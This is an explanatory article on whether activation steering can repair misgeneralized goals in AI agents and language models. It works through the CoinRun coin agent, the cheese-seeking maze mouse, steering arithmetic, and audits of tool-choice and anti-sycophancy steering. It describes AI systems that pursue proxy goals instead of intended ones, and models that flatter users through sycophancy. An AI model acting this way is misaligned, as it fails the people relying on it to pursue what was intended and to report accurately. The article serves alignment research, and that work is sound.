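# Activation steering as a way to correct a misgeneralized goal

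## Misgeneralized goals and how activation steering works

Activation steering techniques change a neural network's behavior by editing the numbers it computes while it runs, without changing the weights set during training. Researchers have used them to shift the tone, topic and truthfulness of language models. Some hope they can also correct goal misgeneralization, a fault in which a trained system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. If the wrong goal has an identifiable place inside the network, an engineer could weaken it there without retraining the system. It is hard to establish whether such an edit changes the goal itself or only some of the behavior the goal produces.

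### An agent that runs past the coin

CoinRun is a simple two-dimensional video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play it by reinforcement learning, a method that makes rewarded actions more likely. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin, which lay at the far right of every training level, against a wall. When the researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places, the agent still cleared the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

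The paper defines goal misgeneralization as occurring when an agent earns low reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward. Here, the intended goal R is to get the coin, and the proxy goal R′ is to move right. An agent that falls into a pit also earns low reward, but the definition excludes this case because it is a failure of capability.

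Langosco and colleagues make "acting capably" precise by comparing two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of one run. They write p_agt(τ) for the probability of that run under a mixture of policies that each pursue some reward, and p_dev(τ) for its probability under a mixture of policies that need not pursue anything. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if test reward is low and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average. They could calculate both in a small grid world. A run toward the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed policy, while a run that broke down when the starting point moved had a probability of 0.0674. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for CoinRun they had to infer the goal from behavior.

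That inference takes some care, because an agent that isn't pursuing coins will still reach many of them by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. This small gap may be due only to the standard agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Training didn't fix this because R and R′ give the same reward on the training levels. Any path to the coin is also a path to the right-hand end, so a policy that seeks coins and a policy that runs right collect the same 10 points every time. The training algorithm strengthens behavior based only on reward, so which policy the agent learns depends on inductive bias, the tendency of the network and the algorithm to favor some solutions over others. Langosco and colleagues expect this bias to favor proxies, which may depend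 on simpler features or give reward more often along the way. The reward function contains no mistake, since coins still earn 10 points at test time and the agent scores badly by that measure.

Training data can distinguish the two goals only if it includes cases where they lead to different behavior. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agent went for it far more often. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the failure and found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level in training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere at test. Steering instead uses what a researcher can learn by looking inside the network.

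What the researcher should look for is less obvious than it sounds. Langosco and colleagues' network has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest just before the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the wall permeable, though, the actor went straight through it in all 114 runs that reached it. So the actor had learned "move right" and the critic something closer to "be at the wall". Anyone hunting for *the* goal in this network would find at least two candidates, neither of them the coin. (The same researchers trained a mouse to find cheese in a maze, with a similar result, and that mouse became the main test case for steering a goal.)

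### What there is to edit

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds constants called biases, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function before passing the result on. The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations. The network computes new activations for each input, but its weights and biases stay the same. A list of d activations is a vector, which one can picture as a point in d-dimensional space.

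Language models are mostly transformers, a design that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each. In GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, each vector holds 1,600 numbers. The vector works as a running total:

x(next layer) = x(this layer) + what this layer computed

This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer reads it, does its calculation and adds the result back. Attention modules bring in information from other tokens, while multilayer perceptrons process each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, anything inserted at layer 10 remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. Game-playing agents like the CoinRun one typically use convolutional networks, whose activations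 form grids that roughly match regions of the screen, but these activations can be edited in the same way.

A direction is a line in the space of activations along which some property varies. If u is a vector of length 1 pointing along that line, the dot product h·u, which multiplies h and u entry by entry and sums the results, measures how far the activation vector h extends in that direction. Much steering work assumes that networks encode concepts as directions, and the evidence for this is decent but imperfect. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, on the outputs of individual attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention module) in the language model LLaMA-7B. The best head separated true from false answers with 83.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But a second direction at right angles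 to the first also beat chance, so that head encoded "truth" along more than one direction.

### The arithmetic of an edit

The usual way to get a steering vector is a difference in means. Collect a set P of inputs that have some property and a set N of inputs that lack it, record the activations at one layer, and subtract the averages:

v = mean of h over P − mean of h over N

Li and colleagues compared steering along the difference in means with steering along the direction their probes had learned. Their score is truthfulness multiplied by informativeness. Unedited LLaMA-7B scored 30.5%. With each direction at its best strength, the model scored 31.2% with a random direction, 34.8% with the probe's direction and 42.3% with the difference in means. The direction that best classifies activations is evidently not always the best one for steering.

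Each of the two sets can contain just one prompt. In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added the difference, multiplied by a coefficient, while the model processed the prompt "I hate you because". The unsteered model continued with an insult, and the steered model with a declaration of love. They chose the layer and the coefficient by trying many combinations. Middle layers worked best, and coefficients were typically between 3 and 15 in absolute value.

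With a vector in hand, the simplest edit adds it:

h′ = h + αv

Here α is the coefficient, and a negative α subtracts. A different edit, projection, removes whatever component h has along the direction:

h′ = h − (h·u)u, where u = v/|v|

Clamping sets an activation to a chosen value c, whatever the network computed:

h′ᵢ = c, with all other activations unchanged

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes steering the maze agent by setting one activation out of 32,768 to +5.5.

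A layer with only two activations can show how these edits differ. Suppose two inputs with the property give (4, 3) and (2, 5), which average to (3, 4), and two inputs without it give (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which average to (0, 0). Then v = (3, 4). Its length is √(9 + 16) = 5, so u = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose two new inputs, A and B, have activations (2, 1) and (5, 5). The component of A along u is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and the component of B is 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7.

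| Edit | A becomes | A along u | B becomes | B along u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 | (5, 5) | 7 |
| Add v (α = 1) | (5, 5) | 7 | (8, 9) | 12 |
| Subtract v (α = −1) | (−1, −3) | −3 | (2, 1) | 2 |
| Project out u | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| Clamp first activation to 4 | (4, 1) | 3.2 | (4, 5) | 6.4 |

Subtraction moves every input by the same amount, which takes A well below zero, the average for inputs without the property, and leaves B above it. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) raises this objection to uniform addition and proposes scaling the edit by each input's own projection. With a coefficient of −1, this gives the projection formula. Subtraction preserves the difference between A and B, but projection maps them to the same point because they differ only along u, so no later layer can recover the difference from this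 vector.

Steering can also work trivially. If v is the difference in activations between an input with the property and its twin without it, subtracting v from the first input's activations gives exactly the second's. This proves nothing about whether v works on other inputs, which is the only interesting question about a steering vector. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), the blog post by Turner, Mini, Grietzer and others that preceded the maze paper, addresses this problem by computing the vector with the agent at its starting square and then applying it throughout the maze, where subtracting it no longer gives exactly the twin's activations.

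### A bias term that someone can switch off

Adding a constant vector may look like an exotic operation, but every neural network already does it. If a layer computes Wx + b, where W holds the weights and b the biases, then steering its output gives

Wx + b + αv = Wx + (b + αv)

and a layer with the bias b + αv would behave identically. Li and colleagues used this to write their intervention permanently into a model's bias terms and released the result, an edited version of Llama 2. The equivalence depends on where the bias sits. As *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) points out, a bias placed inside a block has to pass through the block's own function before it reaches the residual stream, whereas a vector added to the stream can push in any direction at all.

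Changing only a model's biases can have a large effect. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze all the weights of several language models and used reinforcement learning to train one added vector per layer. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on a competition mathematics benchmark from 28.73% to 65.27%, compared with 70.44% when they trained every weight. They think the vectors amplified skills the model already had. The result fits that explanation, although their claim that a vector can't create a new skill is a working assumption.

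Because plain addition is equivalent to adding a constant bias, it pushes equally hard on every input, even when the behavior was already correct. In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) object to this "fixed, global modification" because a small and varied subset of a model's components governs many behaviors, and strong steering harms the rest of the network. With projection and clamping, the size of the change depends on what the network computed, so no constant bias can reproduce them.

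Unless someone adds the vector permanently to the network's biases, its effect lasts only as long as the edit. Once the edit stops, the network computes exactly what it would have computed before on the same input, because its weights haven't changed. With a language model, however, text written under steering stays in the conversation and becomes part of the unsteered model's input. Methods differ in when they apply the edit. Li and colleagues repeat theirs for every new token, while Turner and colleagues add their vector at chosen positions in the prompt.

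### What a direction may encode

A difference in means captures whatever differs between the two sets of inputs. If a researcher found a vector whose subtraction stopped the CoinRun agent from running to the end of the level, that result alone would not show what the subtraction had removed.

The vector may encode something the system perceives, such as the end wall. The network would then process the screen as if there were no wall but would still be attracted to the end of the level, and a wall of a different color might bring the old behavior back. The vector may instead encode the action itself, in which case the agent presses the "right" button less often, including when the coin lies to the right. The researcher hopes that the vector encodes what the system pursues. The agent would then still register the wall and could still run right for other reasons, but the end of the level would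 no longer attract it.

These edits can look exactly alike on a single test level. The researcher then faces much the same problem that arose in training, because several explanations fit every case so far and differ only in their predictions for new ones. Even if an edit removes the attraction to the right, as hoped, it doesn't create an attraction to the coin, and a network that never needed to seek coins may have no such attraction to amplify.

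Steering can change a goal only if the system has a goal representation, meaning activations that carry information about what the system is pursuing and that causally affect its choices. A probe can show that activations carry this information, and editing them can show that they affect choices. But perceptions and motor commands also affect choices, so a change in behavior alone doesn't show whether the edit changed a goal, a perception, or a motor command.

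Researchers have argued since the first maze results over whether steering changes an agent's goal or only its beliefs. One reader of the 2023 blog post asked why it described certain activations as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese, when they might only encode where the cheese is. Turner replied that any motivation must reduce to mechanical operations of this kind, and that changing where the agent "thinks" the cheese is counts as retargeting its motivation. The reader accepted the reduction but raised a practical objection that once an agent makes complicated plans, editing its beliefs about the world doesn't reliably control how it acts on them.

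I find the reader's point the stronger one where correction is concerned, and a second example brings out why.

A comment on a follow-up post, Turner (2023), *Maze-solving agents*, gives the example of an agent whose values are x + y + 10 × [found cheese], where x and y measure how far right and how far up it finishes. An edit that makes the network register an open path to the top-right corner will send the agent there without changing the formula for its values. Turner uses "wants X" more loosely, to mean roughly that something steers the policy toward X in certain contexts, and in that sense the edit does change what the agent wants. The difference matters for predicting what the agent will do in the next maze.

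In language models, too, the output can fail to reflect information present in the network's activations. Li and colleagues found that a probe could pick out true answers from LLaMA-7B's activations about 40 percentage points more accurately than the model answered. The model often gave a false answer even though the information was present. Their intervention narrowed the gap, but as they raised its strength, the model also answered "I have no comment" more often, which is an easy way to avoid falsehood. They do not claim to understand what the edit does to the model's internal representations.

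Researchers can roughly check whether a steering vector is an output direction by comparing it with the vectors the model uses to turn its final activations into tokens. Sinii and colleagues did this with trained steering vectors in a Llama model. The layer 30 vector aligned with the vectors for connectives such as "because" and "therefore", which suggests that it directly affects word choice. The layer 17 vector aligned with those for words about correctness and checking, but this is only a hint of what it does, because later layers can transform a vector before it affects the output.

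### The algebraic value editing conjecture

In March 2023, the blog post on the maze agent gave the first name to the hope that simple vector arithmetic could change a system's goals, calling it the algebraic value editing conjecture. The conjecture was that such edits, with no further training, could deeply change many of the traits that matter for alignment, that is, for whether a system pursues what people intend. The post gave the example of a "niceness vector", made by running a language model on prompts that invite nice and not-nice completions and taking the difference in activations. This vector would then be added whenever the model runs. Had a strong form of the conjecture held, one might have subtracted deception from a model in the same way. The post's assessment of that possibility was "Probably not", followed by "But maybe."

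Early in the project, Turner recorded 60% confidence that such edits could quickly remove or modify a language model's values. He lowered this to 35% on March 4, after several other vectors had failed on the maze agent, and raised it to 65% on March 9, after further results and some reading of related work.

In the follow-up post he explained why the idea excited him. If vectors combine without interfering, and each can be strongly or weakly added, strongly or weakly subtracted, or left out, then n vectors give about 5ⁿ configurations of a single model. He also said he did not know why any of it worked. Adding ten times a vector should push the activations far outside their range in training, and he could not explain why the later layers still produced sensible behavior.

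*Activation Addition*, which Turner and colleagues published in August 2023, made a narrower claim than the earlier conjecture about values. It claimed control over "high-level properties of output like topic and sentiment", which concerns what a model writes, and the experiments support it. Turner had already distinguished the two in March, when he wrote that even if the edits worked on language models, whether they worked "well or deeply or reliably" was a separate question.

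## What distinguishes repair from a change in behavior

An engineer could stop the CoinRun agent from running past the coin by making it stand still, but the agent would be no more likely to collect coins. A correction like this is a patch, which suppresses the unwanted behavior in the cases someone tested. A repair produces the intended behavior, works in new situations, and leaves correct behavior intact.

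### Five tests

A steering edit should pass five tests before anyone says that it repaired a goal:

1. Arrival: the system does the right thing, and doesn't merely stop doing the wrong one.
2. Preservation: behavior that was correct before the edit stays correct.
3. Transfer: the correction holds in situations unlike those the researchers used to build it.
4. Use: later computation in the network uses the edited value as a goal.
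5. Specificity: random edits of equal size don't do as well.

An edit achieves arrival if the CoinRun agent stops running to the end wall and, on the test level, turns left and takes a coin behind it. For preservation, the agent must still collect coins at the far right and jump over the lava. For transfer, it must find coins in levels with new layouts and scenery. To test use, a researcher can keep the edit fixed and move the coin. If the edit gave the agent the goal of reaching coins, the agent will go left for a coin on the left and climb for one on a ledge, but if the edit only added a leftward push, the agent will go left wherever the coin is.

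Researchers can test arrival, preservation and transfer with only a record of what the system did. They also test specificity by comparing behavior, but they need access to the activations to make the random edits. Use is the only test that concerns what happens inside the network. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) count an edit as changing a model's internal state only if a later computation uses the edited value according to what that state means. They met this criterion in one controlled case, by editing an intermediate result that a model had stored and checking that the model applied the next step of the task to the new value.

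### Counting where decisions land

A language model agent has to decide whether to call an outside tool, such as a flight search. In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, Li and Li (2026) audited steering edits meant to correct this decision. In their main benchmark, When2Call, the model can call a tool, ask the user for missing information, answer directly or decline. Its decision is whichever of four written-out responses it scores as most probable.

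Nobody has shown that errors in tool choice come from a misgeneralized goal, but the audit is still useful because it has four possible actions. If a model can only refuse or comply, any edit that stops it from taking the wrong action makes it take the right one, so a test for the right action can't fail. With four actions, an edit can move the model from one error to another.

Li and Li group errors by what the model should have done and what it did instead. Their most careful experiments covered one group, in which the model called a tool when it should have declined. They trained a linear classifier to recognize these cases from the activations at a late layer. When the classifier fires, the model processes the input a second time, with a steering vector added at an earlier layer. To make the vector, they calculated the direction in activation space that would most raise the score of the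 right action relative to the wrong one for each training error, then averaged these directions. They fixed the vector, its strength and the pass marks before they opened the test set of 548 items.

Call the number of errors in the group N. After the edit, A of them arrive at the right action, O move to some other wrong action, and the rest stay where they were. Two measures follow:

target-hit rate = A / (A + O)

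target gain = (A − O) / N

Collateral damage, the harm an edit does to behavior that was already correct, also gets two measures. If the edit breaks B correct decisions, then

damage among all correct decisions = B / (all correct decisions)

damage among touched decisions = B / (correct decisions on which the classifier fired)

Qwen3-8B made 87 errors of the chosen kind. The classifier missed 15 of them, and another 20 stayed tool calls despite the edit. The other 52 changed from the wrong action, 38 to the right one and 14 to a different error. The target-hit rate is 38/52 = 0.73, and the target gain is (38 − 14)/87 = 0.276. The two measures can differ widely because the hit rate excludes every error that the edit failed to move. An edit that moved only one error, to the right action, would have a perfect hit rate but a target gain of 1/87, or about 0.01.

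| Model | Errors | Left the wrong action | Reached the right action | Target-hit rate | Target gain | Correct decisions touched | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87 | 52 | 38 | 0.73 | 0.276 | 6 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 124 | 64 | 37 | 0.58 | 0.081 | 50 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 96 | 27 | 17 | 0.63 | 0.073 | 11 | 1 |

Li and Li claimed repair for Qwen3-8B but not for Qwen3-4B or Gemma-2-9B. Their rule for claiming repair had ten conditions, including that the 95% confidence interval for the target-hit rate lie entirely above 0.5 and the interval for the target gain entirely above zero. Qwen3-4B's interval for the hit rate ran from 0.46 to 0.70, Gemma-2-9B's also extended below 0.5, and both models' intervals for the target gain included zero.

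A declined claim of repair means that the evidence was too weak, but the edit may still work. By the paper's calculation, confirming a true hit rate of 0.58 would take about 245 decisions that moved away from the wrong action, and Qwen3-4B had 64. The net number of decisions gained would not have distinguished the model whose claim was accepted from Qwen3-4B, since the edits gained 40 and 39.

Even for Qwen3-8B, "repair" overstates the result, because the edit left 49 of the 87 errors uncorrected. The benchmark's creators also generated the labels for the right actions automatically, and Li and Li did not check them.

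### Correct decisions that break

Their earlier experiment on the small model Phi-3.5-mini shows how a net gain can conceal damage. The classifier fired on 293 decisions, of which 200 were errors and 93 were correct. The edit fixed 107 errors and broke 52 correct decisions, for a net gain of 55. It therefore broke more than half of the correct decisions it was applied to. Measured against all 264 correct decisions, the rate is 19.7%, but only because the classifier didn't fire on most of them. The edit also turned another 46 errors into different errors, which a net count ignores.

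The number of broken decisions ranged from 16 to 52 across five runs, some with different settings, while the net gain stayed between 53 and 67. Steering only when the classifier was more confident didn't help much. Even when Li and Li required 90% confidence, the edit broke more than half of the correct decisions it touched.

The same change in behavior can repair one decision and damage another. Suppose an edit makes the model ask the user for information instead of searching for flights. If the user forgot to name a departure city, asking is the right move. If the user wants something that no available tool can do, the model should decline, so the edit only replaces one mistake with another. If the request was complete, searching was correct and the edit has introduced an error.

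Qwen3-8B looks much better, with no correct decisions broken, but the edit affected only six decisions. Even if the true rate of breaking correct decisions were 39%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none broken in six (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a rate above 5% would take at least 59 affected decisions with none broken.

The classifier also accounts for much of that record. When Li and Li removed it and steered every decision to call a tool, the same vector broke 29 of 176 correct decisions. This counts against reading the edit as a corrected goal, because a network that pursued the right goal wouldn't need a separate classifier to keep the correction away from cases it already handled well.

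These counts cover only damage to tool choices. Steering can also reduce a model's general capabilities, and *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) proposes limiting this loss in advance. It can also change behaviors it wasn't meant to change, which *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tries to predict.

### Suppressing an answer and redirecting it

Arrival is a demanding test because it is far easier to stop a network from doing something than to make it do a specific other thing. The clearest measurements come from factual recall. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026; first released in November 2025 and since revised) uses the small language model Gemma-2-2B. An attribution graph maps how a model gets from a prompt to an answer. Its nodes are features, the simpler components into which a separately trained network splits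 the model's computations. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph includes features that respond to Dallas, features that respond to Texas and features that promote the answer "Austin".

Birardi and Paulo tried to swap one answer for another by suppressing the features connected with one state and amplifying those connected with a second. They then checked whether the model named the second state's capital. They did the same with books and their authors, products and the founders of the companies that make them, and paintings and their painters. For comparison, they repeated each swap with random features, matching the number of features and their distribution across layers.

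| Subject | Chosen features: old answer suppressed | Chosen features: intended answer produced | Random features: old answer suppressed | Random features: intended answer produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 92.8% | 31.4% | 83.4% | 4.6% |
| Books | 64.4% | 6.7% | 88.1% | 0.0% |
| Products | 64.4% | 23.5% | 87.4% | 0.5% |
| Paintings | 37.8% | 4.4% | 74.4% | 0.0% |

In three of the four subjects, random features removed the old answer more often than the carefully chosen ones did, but they almost never produced the intended replacement. Even the chosen features usually removed the old answer without producing the new one, as happened in 63.3% of swaps between state capitals. Using the best strength and subset of features for each pair raised the success rate for capitals to 72.8%. Random features didn't exceed 7.6% in any subject, even with their strength tuned.

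Anything that disrupts how the model reaches "Austin" will remove that answer, whatever the disrupted features encode. But "Sacramento" will appear only if the amplified features represent it strongly enough to make it more likely than any other word.

The percentages are for capital cities in one small model, so they may not carry over to goals. The reasoning probably does, because an agent has many more ways to stop pursuing a goal than to pursue a particular replacement. In the maze experiments, too, an edit made the agent less attracted to the cheese, but reversing the edit did not make it more attracted. A researcher who records only how often a bad behavior disappeared therefore can't tell a well-aimed edit from a random one.

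### What random edits rule out

For each of the three models in the table of tool choices, Li and Li drew 59 random directions, scaled them to the length of the real steering vector, and applied them whenever the classifier fired. On Qwen3-8B, the best random direction had a target gain of 0.023, compared with 0.276 for the real vector. On the other two models, no random direction had a target gain above zero. The p-value is (1 + 0)/(59 + 1), or about 0.017, the smallest that 59 comparisons can give.

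Their earlier experiments gave less clear results. On Phi-3.5-mini, a random direction produced a net gain of 14 decisions, and so did the real vector with its sign reversed. On Mistral-7B, the real vector produced a net gain of 12, while random directions averaged 29, and 17 of 20 did at least as well as the real vector. The real vector also failed the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, where as many as 5 of 20 random directions matched its effect. The records for Mistral and Llama are more limited, so these results don't show that no useful direction exists in those models.

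A random edit can improve accuracy when most of the decisions it is applied to are errors. On Phi-3.5-mini, the classifier selected 200 errors and 93 correct decisions, so an edit that changed decisions at random would have had more errors to fix by chance than correct decisions to spoil. A positive gain is therefore weak evidence of repair until someone has measured what random edits achieve on the same cases.

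Outperforming random directions is still a fairly weak test of a steering vector. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.025 for the 1,600 dimensions of GPT-2-XL. A random direction is therefore almost at right angles to the steering vector. The comparison can show that the effect depends on the vector's direction, but not that the researcher has correctly labeled what the vector encodes.

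*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) made a harder comparison, using a vector for reducing sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy, in Qwen3-14B. It also matched the edits by how much each one changed the model's output probabilities on unrelated prompts, rather than by length, because two vectors of the same length can disturb a model to very different degrees.

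The vector had a larger effect than each of the 320 random directions. It was then rebuilt 320 times from the same pairs of examples, each time with one member of each pair labeled sycophantic at random. Four of the rebuilt vectors had a larger effect than the original, so the original missed the pass mark set in advance.

That failure is hard to interpret. A quarter of the rebuilt vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original, and the four that beat it were all above 0.8, so they were nearly copies of it. As Luo and colleagues point out, the comparison can't cleanly separate the real vector from vectors that resemble it. Because the usual control is too easy and this one is partly contaminated, a researcher would do well to report both.

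### Transfer and use remain open

Li and Li based all their formal verdicts on a single benchmark, and they acknowledge that their results do not establish transfer to other benchmarks or to real use. Luo and colleagues did test their anti-sycophancy vectors on independent data. The shift in how strongly the model preferred one answer carried over only in the Qwen model, and the gain in accuracy did not carry over in any of the settings they selected.

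In Li and Li's audit, steering was not clearly better at correcting errors than a method that leaves the activations alone and adds a fixed adjustment to the scores of the possible actions. On Qwen3-8B, the score adjustment corrected 37 errors and steering corrected 38. The adjustment changed more errors to other wrong actions, 21 against 14, but the difference was not statistically significant. On Qwen3-4B, the adjustment corrected more errors than steering, 44 against 37, but it also turned six correct decisions into errors, compared with one for steering.

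An adjustment to the final scores can't change anything the network computed before them, including whatever it represents about its goal. Since this adjustment corrected about as many decisions as steering did, the number of corrected decisions is not evidence that steering changed a goal. Li and Li do not claim that it did, and they did not trace how later layers processed the edit.

### If a goal is only behavior

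One might object that a system's goal is nothing more than its behavior across situations. On this view, saying that an agent wants coins just summarizes how it would act in every possible level, and there is no further fact inside the network for a researcher to discover. This isn't a fringe position in the study of goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues define the term by comparing explanations of an agent's runs, without referring to its activations.

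The objection does not undermine arrival or preservation, because both already concern behavior. Transfer becomes more important. If the goal is the whole pattern of behavior, an edit that corrects only the tested cases leaves most of the old goal in place.

Specificity is also still useful as a test of what caused the change, whatever a goal turns out to be. If random edits work just as well, a researcher has no reason to credit the chosen direction or to expect it to work on the next case.

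The use test, which counts an edit as a repair only if later layers treat it as a goal, faces an objection. Suppose two edits produce the same behavior in every possible situation, but later layers treat one as a goal while the other merely biases the output. On the behavioral view, both edits gave the system the same goal. Shih and colleagues are right that identical behavior doesn't imply identical computation, but a defender of the behavioral view can accept this and deny that "goal" refers to the computation.

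This reply depends on a complete record of behavior, but researchers can test only a few hundred cases and have to guess about the rest. Behavior will settle the question if a researcher can build a level where a leftward push and an attraction to coins lead to different actions. But when nobody can safely stage the decisions that matter in advance, the best available evidence of what the system will do may be how later layers use the edited value. Even someone who thinks goals are only behavior should want that evidence, because it bears on whether the correction will transfer to untested cases.

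## The cheese vector and the maze-solving agent

Mazes help distinguish one goal from another because a researcher can put the target anywhere and watch where the agent goes. Langosco and colleagues trained their cheese-seeking mouse in randomly generated mazes. If the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training, the mouse later ignored cheese placed elsewhere and went to the corner. They also varied the size of the upper-right region where the cheese could appear, from 1 to 16. The mouse kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

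The mouse that other researchers later steered had trained with its cheese somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. Its network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. At each step it receives a 64 × 64 pixel image of the whole maze and chooses to move up, down, left or right, or stay put. It has no memory of earlier steps. The mouse always starts at the bottom left, and the mazes contain no loops, so only one direct route joins any two squares.

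Unlike the CoinRun agent, this mouse could not have collected every reward while ignoring its target. If it had only run to the corner, it would often have missed cheese a few squares away, so training must have given it some tendency to approach cheese. An edit meant to strengthen the intended goal can therefore build on that tendency.

### What the mouse does in new mazes

When the cheese is in an unfamiliar place, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes to the top-right corner. Occasionally it does neither. In maze 0, for example, it tends to settle in a dead end well below the corner.

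In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Mini and colleagues tested if a maze's layout predicts whether the mouse reaches the cheese. They ran the mouse in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 runs in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the maze had a "decision square", where the mouse had to choose between the route to the cheese and the route to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs, so always guessing "cheese" would be 71.4% accurate.

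They then fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. It used three distances:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The regression predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes that were not used to fit it, which cut the error rate from 28.6% to 17.6%. All three distances had negative weights, so the mouse was less likely to reach the cheese as any of them grew.

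The last of the three factors is odd, because a mouse that planned efficient routes would care only about the number of steps. Cheese just behind a wall looks close but may be many steps away. Mini and colleagues suspect that visual closeness influences the mouse, but they are more cautious about it than about the number of steps. In a second set of mazes, visual closeness failed to predict the outcome in some regressions.

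The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most for correcting the mouse's behavior. In one maze from the 2023 blog post that preceded the paper, the mouse makes a detour of four squares for cheese near the corner, but in another it won't go two squares out of its way for cheese farther from the corner. Cheese seems to attract the mouse less the farther it is from where it was placed in training. A correction would have to make distant cheese as attractive as cheese near the corner without impairing the mouse's ability to navigate mazes.

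### Subtracting the cheese vector

The first edit the team tried was the simplest they could think of. For a given maze, it works like this:

1. Draw the maze twice, once with the cheese and once without, with the mouse at its starting square both times.
2. Run the network on both pictures and record the activations at a layer about halfway through.
3. Subtract the activations without cheese from the activations with cheese. The result is the cheese vector.
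4. Let the mouse move through the maze with the cheese in place. At every step, subtract the cheese vector from the activations at that layer, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

The layer has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations, so the cheese vector has 128 × 16 × 16 = 32,768 entries. Each grid works as a rough map of the screen. The team tried the subtraction at all the available layers and chose one where the result looked interesting. Like the "Love" minus "Hate" vector, the cheese vector comes from a single pair of inputs.

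With the intervention, the median probability that the mouse would turn toward the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03 across 100 mazes. The mouse mostly turned toward the corner instead, and the probability of other moves, such as standing still or going back, hardly changed.

The team worried that any disturbance of this size might do the same. To check, they added a vector of random numbers, about as large as the cheese vector's entries, at the same layer. The mouse's movements became somewhat incoherent, with no clear route to anything. This control is weak by the standards of later work, since the post shows a map of only one maze and gives no counts. The comparison is still informative because the random vector damaged the mouse's ability to navigate, while the cheese vector left it navigating well to a different place.

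Subtracting the cheese vector is often cited, correctly, as an early success in steering an agent's goal, but it steered the agent away from the intended goal, the cheese, and toward the proxy, the corner. A mouse that usually went to the cheese misgeneralized almost every time after the edit.

### The top-right vector

In January 2023, Turner had failed to find any other useful vector for this mouse. A colleague then remarked that if the value editing conjecture were true, there should be more than one in the maze setting. Turner gave himself a day to find another, and his first idea worked, though he had given it only a 30% chance.

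The idea came from an observation by Grietzer, one of the paper's authors. Smaller mazes don't fill the whole picture, so their top-right square can lie well short of the picture's own corner. The mouse was more strongly drawn to the top right when it could reach a square closer to that extreme corner. Turner therefore took a maze, opened a corridor to the extreme corner, and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one, with the mouse at the start both times. (The formula in the paper's main text has the two mazes the other way round, but its appendix agrees with Turner's post.)

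Adding this vector drew the mouse to the corner. In maze 0, where the mouse normally stops at a dead end, it went all the way up. The effect did not increase steadily with the coefficient. In maze 0, a coefficient of 0.5 had little effect, and a coefficient of 1 worked well. At 10, most of the mouse's behavior returned to normal, and at 20 it mostly moved down or left. The vector had no effect in some small mazes.

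A top-right vector from one maze often worked in another. The vector from maze 0 led the mouse to the top-right corner of maze 2, but in maze 28 its effect was more like "go up, then right", and the mouse didn't quite reach the corner. A vector from the small maze 1 drew the mouse to the middle of the much larger maze 60, which suggests that the vector encoded a place on the screen more than a general attraction to corners.

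Turner also applied both vectors at once, subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector. The mouse ignored the cheese and went to the extreme corner. Mini and colleagues had half expected the vectors to interfere with each other, because training had not prepared the network for either.

### The two edits that would have helped

Each vector can be added or subtracted, which gives four edits. Two favor the proxy goal and two favor the intended one.

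| Edit | Goal it should favor | Effect on the mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | Corner (proxy) | Large: it mostly ignores the cheese |
| Add the top-right vector | Corner (proxy) | Large: it is drawn to the corner |
| Add the cheese vector | Cheese (intended) | Almost none |
| Subtract the top-right vector | Cheese (intended) | Almost none |

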